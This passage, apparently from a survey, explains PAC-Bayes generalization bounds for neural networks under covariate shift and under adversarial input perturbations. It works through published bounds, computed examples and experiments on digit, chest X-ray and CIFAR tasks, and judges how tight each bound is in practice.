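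The unobservable term is |J_T − J_S|, the change in shared error. Germain and colleagues assume that it is small and omit it when they turn the bound into a learning algorithm, which minimises a weighted sum of source error, difference in disagreement and KL divergence. They tested the algorithm on two interlocking half-moons of points, one per class, with a target made by rotating the source. At 30 degrees it misclassified 10.3 percent of target points, compared with 21.0 percent for the same kind of classifier without adaptation. At 90 degrees it misclassified 68.7 percent, which is worse than chance. A large rotation moves points of one class to where the other class used to be, so the models agree on the wrong labels, and only the omitted term would measure the resulting increase in shared error.

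For neural networks, the omitted term can account for nearly all of the difference between source and target risk. Posteriors for trained networks are usually narrow, so the models drawn from Q are almost the same. As Q shrinks to a single model, disagreement falls to zero in both domains and the shared error becomes the risk. The bound then becomes R_T ≤ R_S + |R_T − R_S|, which is always true but useless without target labels.

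### The multiplicative bound

The other route keeps the target disagreement, which is observable, and replaces only the target's shared error. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, did this with the density ratio. Under covariate shift, if no input is more than β∞ times as likely in the target as in the source, then an error of probability J_S on the source has a probability of at most β∞ · J_S on the target. This gives

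R_T ≤ D_T/2 + β∞ · J_S + η.

The last term, η, covers target inputs that cannot occur in the source. It equals their share of the target distribution multiplied by the highest error rate on them of any model in the class. Measuring η requires target labels, because the source contains no examples from that region. If overlap holds, η is zero and the bound has no unobservable error term, although β∞ must still be determined.

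The bound is exact when the domains are identical, because β∞ is then 1. Under a shift, it can be very loose. In the earlier camera example, β∞ is 50. For a single model, the disagreement is zero and the shared error equals the source risk of 1.6 percent, so the bound is about 80 percent, while the true target risk is 30.5 percent. The bound is too high because it multiplies the errors on day images by 50 as well, although day images are rarer in the target than in the source.

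A more general version with a parameter q replaces β∞ · J_S with β_q · J_S^(1−1/q), where β_q is the q-th root of the source average of the density ratio's q-th power. A rare but very large ratio raises β_q less than it raises the maximum, β∞. Redko and colleagues note that different values of q recover known distances such as the χ² and Rényi divergences. With q = 2, the camera's bound falls to about 63 percent.

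All of these formulas use the true distributions. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) converts both bounds into versions computed from a labelled source sample and an unlabelled target sample. These versions have added complexity terms that contain KL(Q‖P). In the multiplicative bound, β∞ multiplies both the source error and the source complexity term.

### The importance-weighted bound

If the density ratio of every source example is known, there is no need to multiply all errors by the largest one. Breitholtz and Johansson (2022), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, gave each error its own weight. They began with another PAC-Bayes bound by McAllester, which holds for any γ between 0 and 1 that one chooses in advance:

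average R over Q ≤ (1/γ) · average R̂ over Q + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1−γ)n).

This form suits models with few training errors, because its complexity term shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

To adapt it, weight the loss on each source example by its density ratio, so that the source average equals the target risk. But the theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, and the weighted loss can be as high as β∞. So divide it by β∞, apply the theorem, and multiply the whole inequality by β∞ again. The weighted empirical risk returns to its original size, while the complexity term is now β∞ times as large:

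average R_T over Q ≤ (1/γ) · average weighted R̂ over Q + β∞ · (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1−γ)n).

Suppose the weighted empirical risk is 0.02, the KL divergence is 1,000, there are 50,000 examples, γ is 0.5 and δ is 0.05. The error term is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. The complexity term, before it is multiplied by β∞, is 1,003/25,000, or about 0.04. With no shift, the bound is therefore about 0.08. With β∞ = 11 it is 0.04 + 0.44 = 0.48, barely below the 0.5 error rate of random guessing on a balanced two-class task. With β∞ = 100 it is about 4.05, which is vacuous. With the model's measured error unchanged, the bound passes 1 when β∞ reaches about 24.

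A data-dependent prior helps much more here than in the i.i.d. case, because β∞ also multiplies the amount by which the prior lowers the bound. Suppose the prior is trained on 15,000 of the examples, and the KL divergence falls to 50 on the remaining 35,000.

| Largest density ratio β∞ | Bound with KL = 1,000 and n = 50,000 | Bound with KL = 50 and n = 35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
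| 2.5 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 11 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 4.05 | 0.34 |

One can read these ratios as subgroup sizes. Breitholtz and Johansson give the example of a model trained on all patients with a condition and used only for women. If 40 percent of the patients are women, β∞ is 2.5. A ratio of 11 corresponds to a subgroup of 9 percent of the source, and a ratio of 100 to a subgroup of 1 percent.

### Which published bounds can be computed

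Few papers that prove a bound for domain adaptation also compute it. Breitholtz and Johansson tabulated 25 such bounds and asked whether one could calculate each for a neural network without target labels, assuming covariate shift and overlap. The table below groups the bounds by the obstacle that led them to set each aside. Many of the bounds in the top row also contain λ.

| Result for neural networks | Number of bounds | Distances used |
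|---|---|---|
| The distance is too hard to compute | 10 | HΔH-divergence and its 2006 predecessor, discrepancy distance, localized discrepancy |
| A term such as λ requires target labels | 12 | Wasserstein distance, MMD, f-divergences, disparity discrepancy, disagreement over Q |
| No obstacle in the treatment of the shift | 3 | density ratios (two bounds), integral probability metrics |

An integral probability metric is the largest difference between the averages of a function on the two distributions, over all functions in some family. The MMD and the Wasserstein distance are examples. Chao Zhang and colleagues (2012) gave the bound that uses these metrics without a λ term. The two density-ratio bounds are the multiplicative bound and an earlier one by Corinna Cortes and colleagues (2010).

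Only the multiplicative bound could be used without changes. The bounds by Cortes and by Chao Zhang rely on measures of model-class complexity that nobody can compute for a neural network. Breitholtz and Johansson kept the way these bounds handle the shift and replaced the complexity measure with a PAC-Bayes term. This turned Cortes's bound into the importance-weighted bound, and Chao Zhang's into a bound that adds the MMD between source and target inputs to the source risk.

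The MMD bound assumes that the model's expected loss varies smoothly with the input, in the sense that the MMD's family of functions can bound it. The bound does not involve β∞ or formally require overlap, but without overlap nobody can test the smoothness assumption. With 50,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.05, the allowance for estimating the MMD with a Gaussian kernel adds about 3.7 percentage points to the bound.

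### Two tasks built to suit the theory

Breitholtz and Johansson computed the multiplicative, importance-weighted and MMD bounds, and the additive bound for comparison. They used target labels to calculate the change in shared error for the additive bound. They constructed two tasks in which covariate shift and overlap hold by design, reasoning that a bound that is vacuous even on these tasks is unlikely to be informative on others.

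The digit task is to classify digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, using images from MNIST and MNIST-M, a version in which the digits are blended with patches of photographs. For the digit 0, the source contains 11/12 of the MNIST images and 1/12 of the MNIST-M images. The share of MNIST-M rises by 1/12 with each further digit, and the target contains the remaining images. MNIST-M images of a 0 are therefore about 11 times as frequent in the target as in the source, so β∞ is about 11.

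The medical task uses two collections of chest X-rays, ChestX-ray14 with 112,120 images and CheXpert with 224,316. The source is CheXpert plus a fifth of ChestX-ray14, and the target is the rest of ChestX-ray14. β∞ is again about 11. The model predicts whether an image is labeled "no finding". For most experiments, Breitholtz and Johansson shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels so that they could use the same networks for both tasks.

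Breitholtz and Johansson trained three networks: a version of LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network), a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units, and the much larger ResNet50. For each prior, they trained the network for one epoch (one pass through the data) on a fraction α of the source sample. They then continued training from those weights for five epochs on the whole source sample. The prior and posterior were Gaussians of equal width centred on the two sets of weights, and the bounds used only examples that were not used to train the prior. They approximated averages over the posterior by sampling five pairs of networks. The theorems assume exact averages, so the computed values are close estimates of the certificates, not strict certificates.

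### What the computed values were

Without data-dependent priors, all four bounds were above 1 on both tasks, mostly because of the ordinary PAC-Bayes complexity term. The network's weights move far from an uninformed prior within a few epochs, which makes this term large, and the multiplicative and importance-weighted bounds multiply it by β∞ = 11.

With data-dependent priors, the bounds became much tighter, and some were non-vacuous. The additive bound was the lowest on both tasks, and the importance-weighted bound was slightly higher. Breitholtz and Johansson present the final values only as plots, so the ranking is more certain than any particular value. Their plots mark the range from 0.5 to 1, where a random classifier would fall. A bound in that range is formally non-vacuous but not useful in practice for a two-class task.

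The additive bound was the tightest, but this matters little for deployment because its value included a term computed from target labels. When the KL divergence was low, this term could be a large part of the total. This is expected for a narrow posterior, where the change in shared error nearly equals the change in risk. Among the bounds that can be estimated without target labels, the importance-weighted bound was the tightest.

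The other two bounds were looser. The multiplicative bound applies the factor of 11 to the source error as well as to the complexity term. The MMD bound includes a large distance between the raw images of the two domains, which training cannot reduce because it does not depend on the model. The distance could be measured on learned features instead, but covariate shift in the images does not guarantee covariate shift in the features, so the bound would need another unobservable term.

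Data-dependent priors work so well partly because the posterior starts out at the prior. Early in training, the KL divergence is close to zero, so the importance-weighted bound amounts to a weighted held-out test of a barely trained network. Further training increases the divergence and eventually raises the bound, even if the network is still improving. The networks with the lowest bounds were therefore not the ones with the lowest target error, and Breitholtz and Johansson conclude that the bounds are unsuitable for deciding when to stop training. The fraction α of the data used for the prior also had some effect on the bounds. Using no data for the prior was worst, but a large α left too few examples for evaluating the bound.

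The bounds were more promising for choosing between architectures, since networks that did well on the target also tended to have lower bounds, but Breitholtz and Johansson consider three architectures too few to settle this. In a small experiment with ResNet50 on larger X-ray images, the target error seemed to fall as image size increased, but the lowest bound did not consistently fall with it.

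Like other PAC-Bayes guarantees, this one bounds the average risk of randomly drawn networks, but it also bounds the risk of a majority vote of many of them. The vote errs only when at least half of the networks err, so its risk is at most twice the average risk. An average bound of 0.07 would therefore give a bound of 0.14 for the vote.

### How favourable the tasks were

Breitholtz and Johansson knew the density ratios exactly because they had mixed the data themselves. They calculated the ratios from each image's label and the collection it came from. A hospital would have to estimate them from images alone.

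The X-ray task was especially favourable. No CheXpert image occurs in the target, so every CheXpert image has a density ratio of zero and drops out of the weighted risk. This leaves only the error on the fifth of ChestX-ray14 that went into the source, about 22,000 labelled images from the same distribution as the target. Anyone with these images could hold out 10,000 as a test set and certify any network trained on the rest, with a penalty of 1.2 percentage points and without any theory of distribution shift. The experiment shows that the importance-weighted bound is not hopelessly loose when it is valid, but the result is weak evidence about a deployment without comparable labelled images.

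In such deployments, overlap is the assumption most likely to fail. Breitholtz and Johansson mention a popular benchmark that adapts from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits, two domains with practically no images in common. They also cite a result by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues that overlap disappears in high dimensions even between Gaussian distributions with slightly different means. For example, if images have 1,024 pixels with independent Gaussian values, and the target mean differs from the source mean by a tenth of a standard deviation in every pixel, the density ratio has no upper limit. The importance-weighted bound is therefore vacuous for any sample size. The average squared ratio on the source is about 28,000, so by the usual measure of effective sample size, 50,000 weighted source examples are equivalent to about two examples from the target.

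They advise using the importance-weighted bound with a data-dependent prior if overlap is plausible, and otherwise considering the MMD bound if the loss is likely to vary smoothly. For the general case, they call for task-specific assumptions. Adam Breitholtz's thesis, *Towards practical and provable domain adaptation*, concludes that a new approach might be needed and turns to a setting in which extra information is available during training.

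### Estimating the density ratios

The usual way to estimate density ratios is with a domain classifier that outputs the probability p that an input comes from the target. The ratio is then p/(1 − p). This estimate is very sensitive to p when p is near 1, rising from 99 at p = 0.99 to 199 at p = 0.995. In the example with KL = 50, that increase would raise the bound from 0.34 to 0.64 if the input had the largest ratio. For long texts the ratios are larger still.

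Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, build a PAC-Bayes bound around ratios that a neural network has learned. They split the gap between the target risk and the weighted empirical risk into two parts. One is the usual sampling error, which PAC-Bayes theory can bound. The other is a bias due to errors in the learned ratios:

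bias = source average of (true ratio − learned ratio) × loss.

More source data does not reduce this bias unless the learned ratios also improve. Suppose a network assigns the camera system's night images a ratio of 30 instead of 50, and day images 0.71 instead of 0.51. The weighted error then converges to 18.7 percent as the source sample grows, while the true target risk is 30.5 percent. A bound computed as if the learned ratios were exact could therefore certify an error rate well below the true one. For 0-1 loss, Enabe and Provasi prove that the bias is at most the average absolute error of the ratios on the source. That limit is 40 percentage points here, and adding it to the bound would make the certificate valid but very loose.

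They try to keep the bias small by imposing constraints that the true ratio satisfies. The learned ratios must average 1 on the source, as they do in the camera example. Another constraint can make the weighted source match the target's averages on chosen features. This would catch the camera's error if brightness were one of the features, since the weighted source has 30 percent night images and the target has 50 percent. It would miss an error in any feature left out. A penalty on large ratios also prevents a few examples from dominating the estimate.

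An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound holds at one sample size fixed in advance. If a team recomputes it during training as data arrive and stops when the value looks good, the stated confidence no longer applies. Enabe and Provasi also give an "anytime" bound that holds simultaneously at every sample size above a minimum. The extra penalty in this bound grows extremely slowly with the sample size.

They tested the method on Gaussian data with known ratios and on real tabular data. They report well-calibrated ratios and a lower target error than training without weights or with older ratio estimators. In one case, however, the fixed-sample-size bound covered the target risk less often than promised. Coverage across data splits varied with the size of a shift in the labels, which they take as confirmation that the covariate-shift assumption is essential, rather than as a defect in the bound. This is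 a fair reading of the theorem, but a user without target labels could not have told from the certificate which splits violated the assumption.

### Bounds for forecasts and model updates

*Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) extends the additive bound to data that arrive over time. It uses martingale inequalities instead of assuming independent examples, so each observation can depend on earlier ones. The method freezes a trained forecasting network and places the posterior only on a small correction layer, which keeps the KL divergence manageable. Before each forecast, it measures how much models from the posterior disagree on recent inputs, and it updates the correction layer once the true outcomes arrive.

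Their theorem still includes the change in shared error, which they state nobody can estimate without target labels. In the forecasting experiments, they also replace the theorem's disagreement term with a similar quantity suited to numerical predictions, and use the result as a training penalty. They report better stability and accuracy across several types of forecasting model. These experiments support the bound as a training objective but do not certify a forecast's error.

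*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much the risk on the old distribution changes when a model is replaced by one retrained on new data. For example, a hospital that retrains its model on images from new scanners may want to know whether the new model is worse for patients examined on the old ones. The bound adds the sampling errors of both models, the difference between their outputs, and a penalty for the shift. The penalty is a Wasserstein distance multiplied by the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the input.

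Nobody can calculate that steepest rate for a large network, so the method uses a high percentile, such as the 99th, of the rates measured on held-out examples. The guarantee holds only if that percentile is at least as large as the true maximum. This condition will often fail, because about 1 percent of the held-out examples have rates at or above the 99th percentile. The method works better as a warning signal. A simplified score based on the model change and the shift correlated strongly with the actual change in risk and reliably identified harmful updates on image benchmarks.

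### Ranking models under a controlled shift

Breitholtz and Johansson left open the possibility that a bound too loose to certify a model might still help in choosing one. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility on a larger scale in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. They trained many versions of three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying settings such as the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. For each network, they calculated many measures from the original data, including PAC-Bayes measures, weight norms, calibration errors and the sharpness of the loss (how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly). They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P, which contain corrupted and perturbed versions of the test images.

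Nakai and colleagues scored each measure by comparing networks that differed in only one setting and counting how often the measure ranked them in the same order as their actual loss of accuracy. They also looked at each setting separately, because a measure can do well on average and still fail whenever one setting, such as the learning rate, changes.

Measures that predicted performance on clean images did not reliably predict performance on altered ones, and some families of measures that had looked weak on clean images became more informative. For selecting a single network, measures based on sharpness and on the gradient with respect to the input were among the best, but the ranking of the families depended on the architecture. Nakai and colleagues therefore advise testing a measure on the expected kind of corruption before relying on it. This requires labelled examples of that corruption,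 or at least a way to generate them.

The goal of their selection test was a small gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images, but the model with the smaller gap is not always the better one. For example, a network with 75 percent training accuracy and 65 percent on altered images has a smaller gap than one with 100 and 80 percent. The main analysis reduces this problem by including only networks with a very low training loss, but Nakai and colleagues did not fix the loss threshold in advance and describe the rankings as exploratory. The alterations are also synthetic, and the study does not check whether the label probabilities stay the same for each altered image, as covariate shift requires.

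## PAC-Bayes bounds on error under worst-case perturbation

The bounds in the previous sections compare the source with one fixed target distribution, so they do not directly cover an adversary who studies the model before altering inputs. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) starts from the fact that the adversarial risk on a distribution equals the ordinary risk on a new distribution, in which each input is replaced by its most damaging alteration. That alteration depends on the model, so each candidate model has its own target distribution.

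Researchers studying adversarial robustness therefore fix the perturbation set B(x) first and then bound the adversarial risk from training data. In *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation*, Khim and Loh (2018) described their early bounds as a "sample-based guarantee on the risk of a trained predictor" that holds even when an adversary perturbs the inputs. Such a guarantee requires no data from deployment, because the allowed alterations of the training inputs are known and an altered image keeps its original label. It does assume that the adversary stays inside B(x), which may be hard to ensure. It also assumes that the unaltered inputs still come from the source distribution, so a hospital that changed its scanner would lose the guarantee even if nobody attacked its model.

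### Replacing the loss with its maximum

The worst-case loss of a model h on an example is its highest loss over the allowed alterations:

ℓ_adv(h, x, y) = max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(h(x′), y).

With 0-1 loss, this is 1 if any allowed alteration fools the model and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the adversarial risk.

A PAC-Bayes theorem for bounded losses applies to the worst-case loss without any change to the proof, which requires only that the loss lies in a fixed range, the examples are i.i.d., and the prior does not depend on them. For a given model, the worst-case loss on an example depends only on that example, so the losses on different examples are still independent. The altered inputs depend on the model, but they are used only to calculate the loss, and the theorem's data are still the original examples.

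Xu and Zhang, in the 2026 version of *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, state the theorem in this form. For any β > 0 chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average L_adv over Q ≤ average L̂_adv over Q + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / β + βC² / 8n.

L_adv is the expected worst-case loss, L̂_adv is its average on the training set, and C is the largest value the loss can take. The network in the earlier example was trained on 60,000 images, with KL = 5,000 and δ = 0.05. For 0-1 loss, C is 1, and with β = 49,000 the last two terms add up to 0.204, the same penalty as in the ordinary bound. If the worst-case training error averages 10 percent over Q, the average adversarial risk is at most 30.4 percent. For a given posterior, the adversary raises the training error but not the penalty.

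The maximum is taken separately for each model drawn from Q, so the bound holds even if the adversary knows which model was drawn. As with ordinary risk, the majority vote's adversarial risk is at most twice the average over Q, so it is at most 60.8 percent in this example.

### What attack algorithms measure

The worst-case loss on the training examples is hard to calculate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If an adversary may change each value by up to a small maximum, 2^3072 alterations change every value by exactly that maximum, and many more change some values by less. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) note in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* that finding the worst alteration of an input to a neural network is NP-hard.

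Researchers use attack algorithms instead. The fast gradient method (FGM) calculates the direction in which the loss rises fastest at the original input and moves the input as far in that direction as the perturbation set allows. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Farnia's group calls the projected gradient method, takes many smaller steps, recalculating the direction each time and moving the input back into the set whenever it leaves. AutoAttack runs four different attacks on every input.

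A successful attack proves that the worst-case loss on that input is 1, but after a failed attack, a different one might still succeed. The error rate under attack is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case training error, while the theorem requires the exact value or an upper bound. Suppose PGD fools the network in the example on 10 percent of the training images, but some allowed alteration would fool it on 30 percent. Using the PGD result would give a bound of 30.4 percent on the adversarial risk, when the theorem supports only 50.4 percent. Formal verification can sometimes prove that no allowed alteration works, but exact methods do not scale to large networks.

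An alternative is to bound the error under a specific attack algorithm. The loss after running a fixed algorithm is also bounded and depends only on the example and the model, so the same theorem applies and gives a valid bound, this time with a training error that can be computed. The bound covers only adversaries who use that algorithm. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) point out in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* that attacks keep getting stronger, so a bound for a single attack offers limited protection.

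### Bounds for a single network under a named attack

Farnia's group proved bounds for three attacks: FGM, PGD and a method that penalizes large perturbations instead of strictly limiting their size. Their bounds apply to one trained network with fixed weights, whereas a plain PAC-Bayes bound covers networks with random weights. They got from random weights to fixed ones by adapting an argument that Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues had used for ordinary risk.

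The argument depends on the margin, here the full difference between the correct label's score and the highest other score. A negative margin means an error. It has three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the trained weights and apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to the noisy networks. As before, a smaller σ means a larger penalty.
2. Choose σ so small that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes the margin by less than γ/2 on every possible input.
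3. If the trained network errs on an input, such a noisy network has a margin below γ/2 there. And if the noisy network has a margin below γ/2 on a training example, the trained network has a margin below γ. The trained network's risk is therefore at most the share of training examples on which its margin is below γ, plus the penalty.

The size of the penalty depends on how much noise the network tolerates. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector, and the product of these norms limits how much the whole network can amplify a change. For an input of length ‖x‖, noise in the weights changes the margin by at most

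2e · ‖x‖ · (product of the spectral norms) · (sum over layers of noise norm / weight norm).

Suppose a network has five layers, inputs of norm 10, and noise equal to 0.1 percent of each layer's norm. If every spectral norm is 1, the margin changes by at most 0.27. If every spectral norm is 2, their product is 32 and the margin changes by at most 8.7, so σ must be 32 times smaller to bring the limit back to 0.27.

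Changing a network's weights also changes the attack against it. FGM moves the input a fixed distance ε along the gradient of the loss. Where the gradient is nearly zero, a tiny change in the weights can reverse its direction, which moves the perturbed input to the opposite side of the original. Farnia and co-authors ruled this out by assuming that the gradient has length at least κ at every point within ε of a possible input. They also required smooth activation functions, which excludes the widely used ReLU.

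Their assumption about κ is costly. It multiplies the main part of the FGM penalty by

1 + (ε/κ) · (product of the spectral norms) · (sum over layers i of the product of the first i norms).

For the five-layer network with ε = 0.5 and κ = 0.01, this factor is 251 if all the norms are 1 and about 99,000 if they are 2. The bound goes to infinity as κ approaches zero. Farnia and colleagues measured gradients on training images for a network with controlled spectral norms and found the assumption plausible, but measurements on a sample cannot show that it holds at every point near every possible input. When a network is almost certain of the right answer, the gradient of its cross-entropy loss is close to zero, so very accurate networks may be the most likely to violate the assumption.

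The theory was more useful as a guide to training. Since the penalty grows with the spectral norms, Farnia and colleagues capped them by dividing a layer's weights by a constant whenever its norm exceeded a chosen limit. Without the cap, an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 against FGM had 98 percent accuracy on attacked training images but 54 percent on attacked test images. With the cap, training accuracy fell to 93 percent and test accuracy rose to 63 percent. The cap raised test accuracy by 11 points for PGD, and improved it in almost all of their experiments with other networks and datasets.

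### Comparing worst margins instead of attacks

Xiao and colleagues removed the assumption about gradients, the restriction to one attack and the requirement of smooth activations. They did this by considering only the robust margin, the lowest margin over all allowed alterations of an input, instead of tracking where the attack moves the input. The model classifies every allowed alteration of an input correctly exactly when the robust margin is positive.

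Suppose the noise changes the margin by at most Δ at every point of the perturbation set. Let x₁ be the point where the original network's margin is lowest. The noisy network's margin at x₁ is at most Δ higher, so its lowest margin over the set is also at most Δ higher. The same argument with the networks swapped shows that it is at most Δ lower. The two lowest margins therefore differ by at most Δ, even if they occur at different points.

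The ordinary limit on the effect of weight noise therefore works at the worst-case input as well. The only change is that an altered input can be slightly longer than the original. If every original has length at most r, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R_adv(h) ≤ R̂_adv,γ(h) + O( √( ((r+ε)² d² k ln(dk) Φ + ln(dn/δ)) / (γ² n) ) ),

where Φ = (product of ‖W_i‖₂²) · (sum of ‖W_i‖_F² / ‖W_i‖₂²).

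R_adv is the adversarial risk, and R̂_adv,γ is the share of training examples with a robust margin of at most γ. The network has d layers of at most k units each. ‖W_i‖₂ is the spectral norm of layer i, ‖W_i‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and O(·) hides a constant factor. When ε = 0, this is Neyshabur and colleagues' bound for ordinary risk. If the norm of each perturbation is at most 5 percent of the largest image norm, the main part of the penalty rises by at most 5 percent.

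The proof depends little on the shape of the perturbation set. Xiao and colleagues extend it to any set whose members have limited length, and also to residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output. But R̂_adv,γ still contains the maximum over the set, so computing it exactly is no easier. Running an attack gives only a lower bound on it.

### Values for VGG networks

Xiao and colleagues calculated the penalty for VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, after ordinary training and after adversarial training, which uses attacked versions of the images. The table compares the penalty with the generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error. The robust gap is the same difference measured on attacked images.

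| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ordinary gap | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Bound on ordinary gap | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
| Measured robust gap | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
| Bound on robust gap | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

A gap cannot exceed 1, so all of these bounds are vacuous. The main part of the penalty shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so bringing the CIFAR-10 value of 6 × 10¹⁰ down to 1 would take about 10²⁶ training images if everything else stayed the same. Xiao and colleagues give no values for the bound by Farnia's group, which requires a value for κ. They acknowledge that norm-based bounds are far too large in practice, with or without an adversary, and call this an open problem.

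They see their result as valuable mainly for explaining why networks generalize much worse under attack than on clean images. The extra terms in the robust versions of earlier bounds were one possible reason, but those terms have turned out to be unnecessary. In their view, the likely cause is Φ, which is much larger after adversarial training. The table only partly supports this. Both the bounds and the gaps increase from MNIST to CIFAR-100. But the ratio of the robust bound to the ordinary one rises from 2.4 on MNIST to 45 on CIFAR-10 and 49 on CIFAR-100, while the same ratio for the measured gaps falls from 8.6 to 5.6 to 3.3.

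### Newer uses of the robust bounds

Recent papers extend these bounds to other quantities and architectures. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) bounds the adversarial error on the class where it is highest. This error can be much higher than the average. For example, a model with ten equally common classes could have an adversarial error of 30 percent overall and 80 percent on one class. The proof applies the spectral argument to the confusion matrix, which records how often the model mistakes each class for each of the others. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) analyses networks that take graphs as inputs and update each node using information from its neighbours.

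*S2O* (2026) uses PAC-Bayes theory to design a training method. It restates the robust bounds and adds second-order statistics of the weights (their variances and correlations) to adversarial training.

Xu and Zhang use PAC-Bayes theory to study robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images drops late in training while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. This often begins soon after a planned cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. They treat the distribution of the weights, which fluctuate randomly during training, as the posterior, and calculate how its mean and spread change over time. One term in their bound multiplies the spread in each direction by the curvature of the loss in that direction. This term is large when the weights still fluctuate in directions where small changes greatly increase the loss.

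They tracked this term for a residual network on CIFAR-10, where the adversary could change each colour value by 8 out of 255. When the learning rate fell by a factor of ten at epoch 100, the spread shrank sharply, and the error on attacked test images dropped. By epoch 150, the largest curvatures had risen about fourfold and the gradient noise about twofold. The term grew again as the test error rose. Adversarial weight perturbation, an existing method that penalises high curvature, kept the term smaller and reduced the overfitting.

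These calculations diagnose a trend but do not certify a network. Xu and Zhang used PGD to approximate the worst-case loss, examined at most 20 directions among millions of weights, and omitted the training loss and several other terms from the diagnostic. They acknowledge that existing worst-case bounds are often loose and rely on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

### Averaging over alterations instead of taking the worst

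*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) avoids the maximum by bounding two risks that can be estimated by sampling. Both use a probability distribution over the allowed alterations of each example. The averaged adversarial risk is the probability that a majority vote misclassifies an example after one alteration drawn from this distribution. The averaged-max risk is the probability that it misclassifies the example under at least one of n drawn alterations.

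Sampled alterations can only miss errors, so both quantities are at most the adversarial risk. Viallard's group also proved a limit in the other direction:

averaged risk ≤ averaged-max risk ≤ adversarial risk ≤ averaged risk + TV.

TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of examples altered by sampling and the distribution obtained by applying the worst alteration to every input. A PAC-Bayes bound on the averaged risk limits the left end of this chain, but a safety guarantee has to limit the adversarial risk. Suppose again that, for every input, one in a million allowed alterations fools the vote, and that alterations are drawn uniformly. The averaged risk is then 0.0001 percent, the averaged-max risk with 100 samples is 0.01 percent, and the adversarial risk is 100 percent. TV must therefore be at least 99.9999 percent, the difference between the adversarial risk and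 the averaged risk.

Adding TV to the bound would make it valid for the adversarial risk, but measuring TV requires finding the worst alteration of every input, which averaging was meant to avoid. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, call this distance very hard to estimate in practice.

The averaged risk has a tight bound. The theorem bounds the average risk of the individual voters, and the vote's risk is at most twice that average. The bound's penalty depends on the number of original examples, so drawing more alterations of each one does not reduce it. In the experiments, the voters were decision trees trainable by gradient descent. Viallard and colleagues trained the trees and the prior on about 7,000 images and the posterior on another 5,000. One task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in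 MNIST, with alterations of length at most 1.

The sampled alterations came from running PGD once against the vote defined by the prior, then adding small uniform noise to the result 100 times. The matched defence trained the trees and the vote on alterations of the same kind. The table gives the results for trees whose outputs were rounded to one of the two labels. The last column shows the vote's error when attacked by PGD without added noise.

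| Defence | Risk the bound covers | Measured risk | Bound | Error under ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | averaged | 0.263 | 0.577 | 0.245 |
| None | averaged-max, 100 samples | 0.325 | 0.801 | 0.315 |
| Matched | averaged | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.028 |
| Matched | averaged-max, 100 samples | 0.025 | 0.143 | 0.028 |

With the matched defence, the averaged risk was 2.1 percent and its bound was 6.5 percent, which is informative for a two-class task. Ordinary PGD caused errors on 2.8 percent of the test images, a third more than the averaged risk. That is still below the bound, but the theorem does not guarantee this, and a stronger attack might find more errors.

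PGD is a weak measure of worst-case error, as the undefended vote illustrates. The vote erred on 26.3 percent of the sampled alterations, but ordinary PGD caused errors on only 24.5 percent of images. Unless the added noise pushed some alterations past the size limit, PGD must have missed some errors.

The sampled alterations also come from attacking the prior's vote before the posterior is trained. The certificate therefore covers an adversary who attacked an earlier version of the model and added a little noise. A real adversary with access to the deployed vote would attack it directly.

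### Worst cases that can be calculated or bounded

For some simple models, there is a formula for the worst-case loss. In linear regression, the prediction is w·x, and an alteration of length at most ε can shift it by at most ε‖w‖. The worst squared error is therefore

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖)².

If the original prediction is off by 0.5, ‖w‖ is 2 and ε is 0.1, the worst-case squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.49. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses an exact formula of this kind to prove PAC-Bayes bounds on both ordinary and adversarial loss. It reports that a posterior fitted to the adversarial loss was consistently more robust in experiments than the usual Bayesian posterior. The formula removes the need for an attack algorithm, but the bounds mainly cover linear regression.

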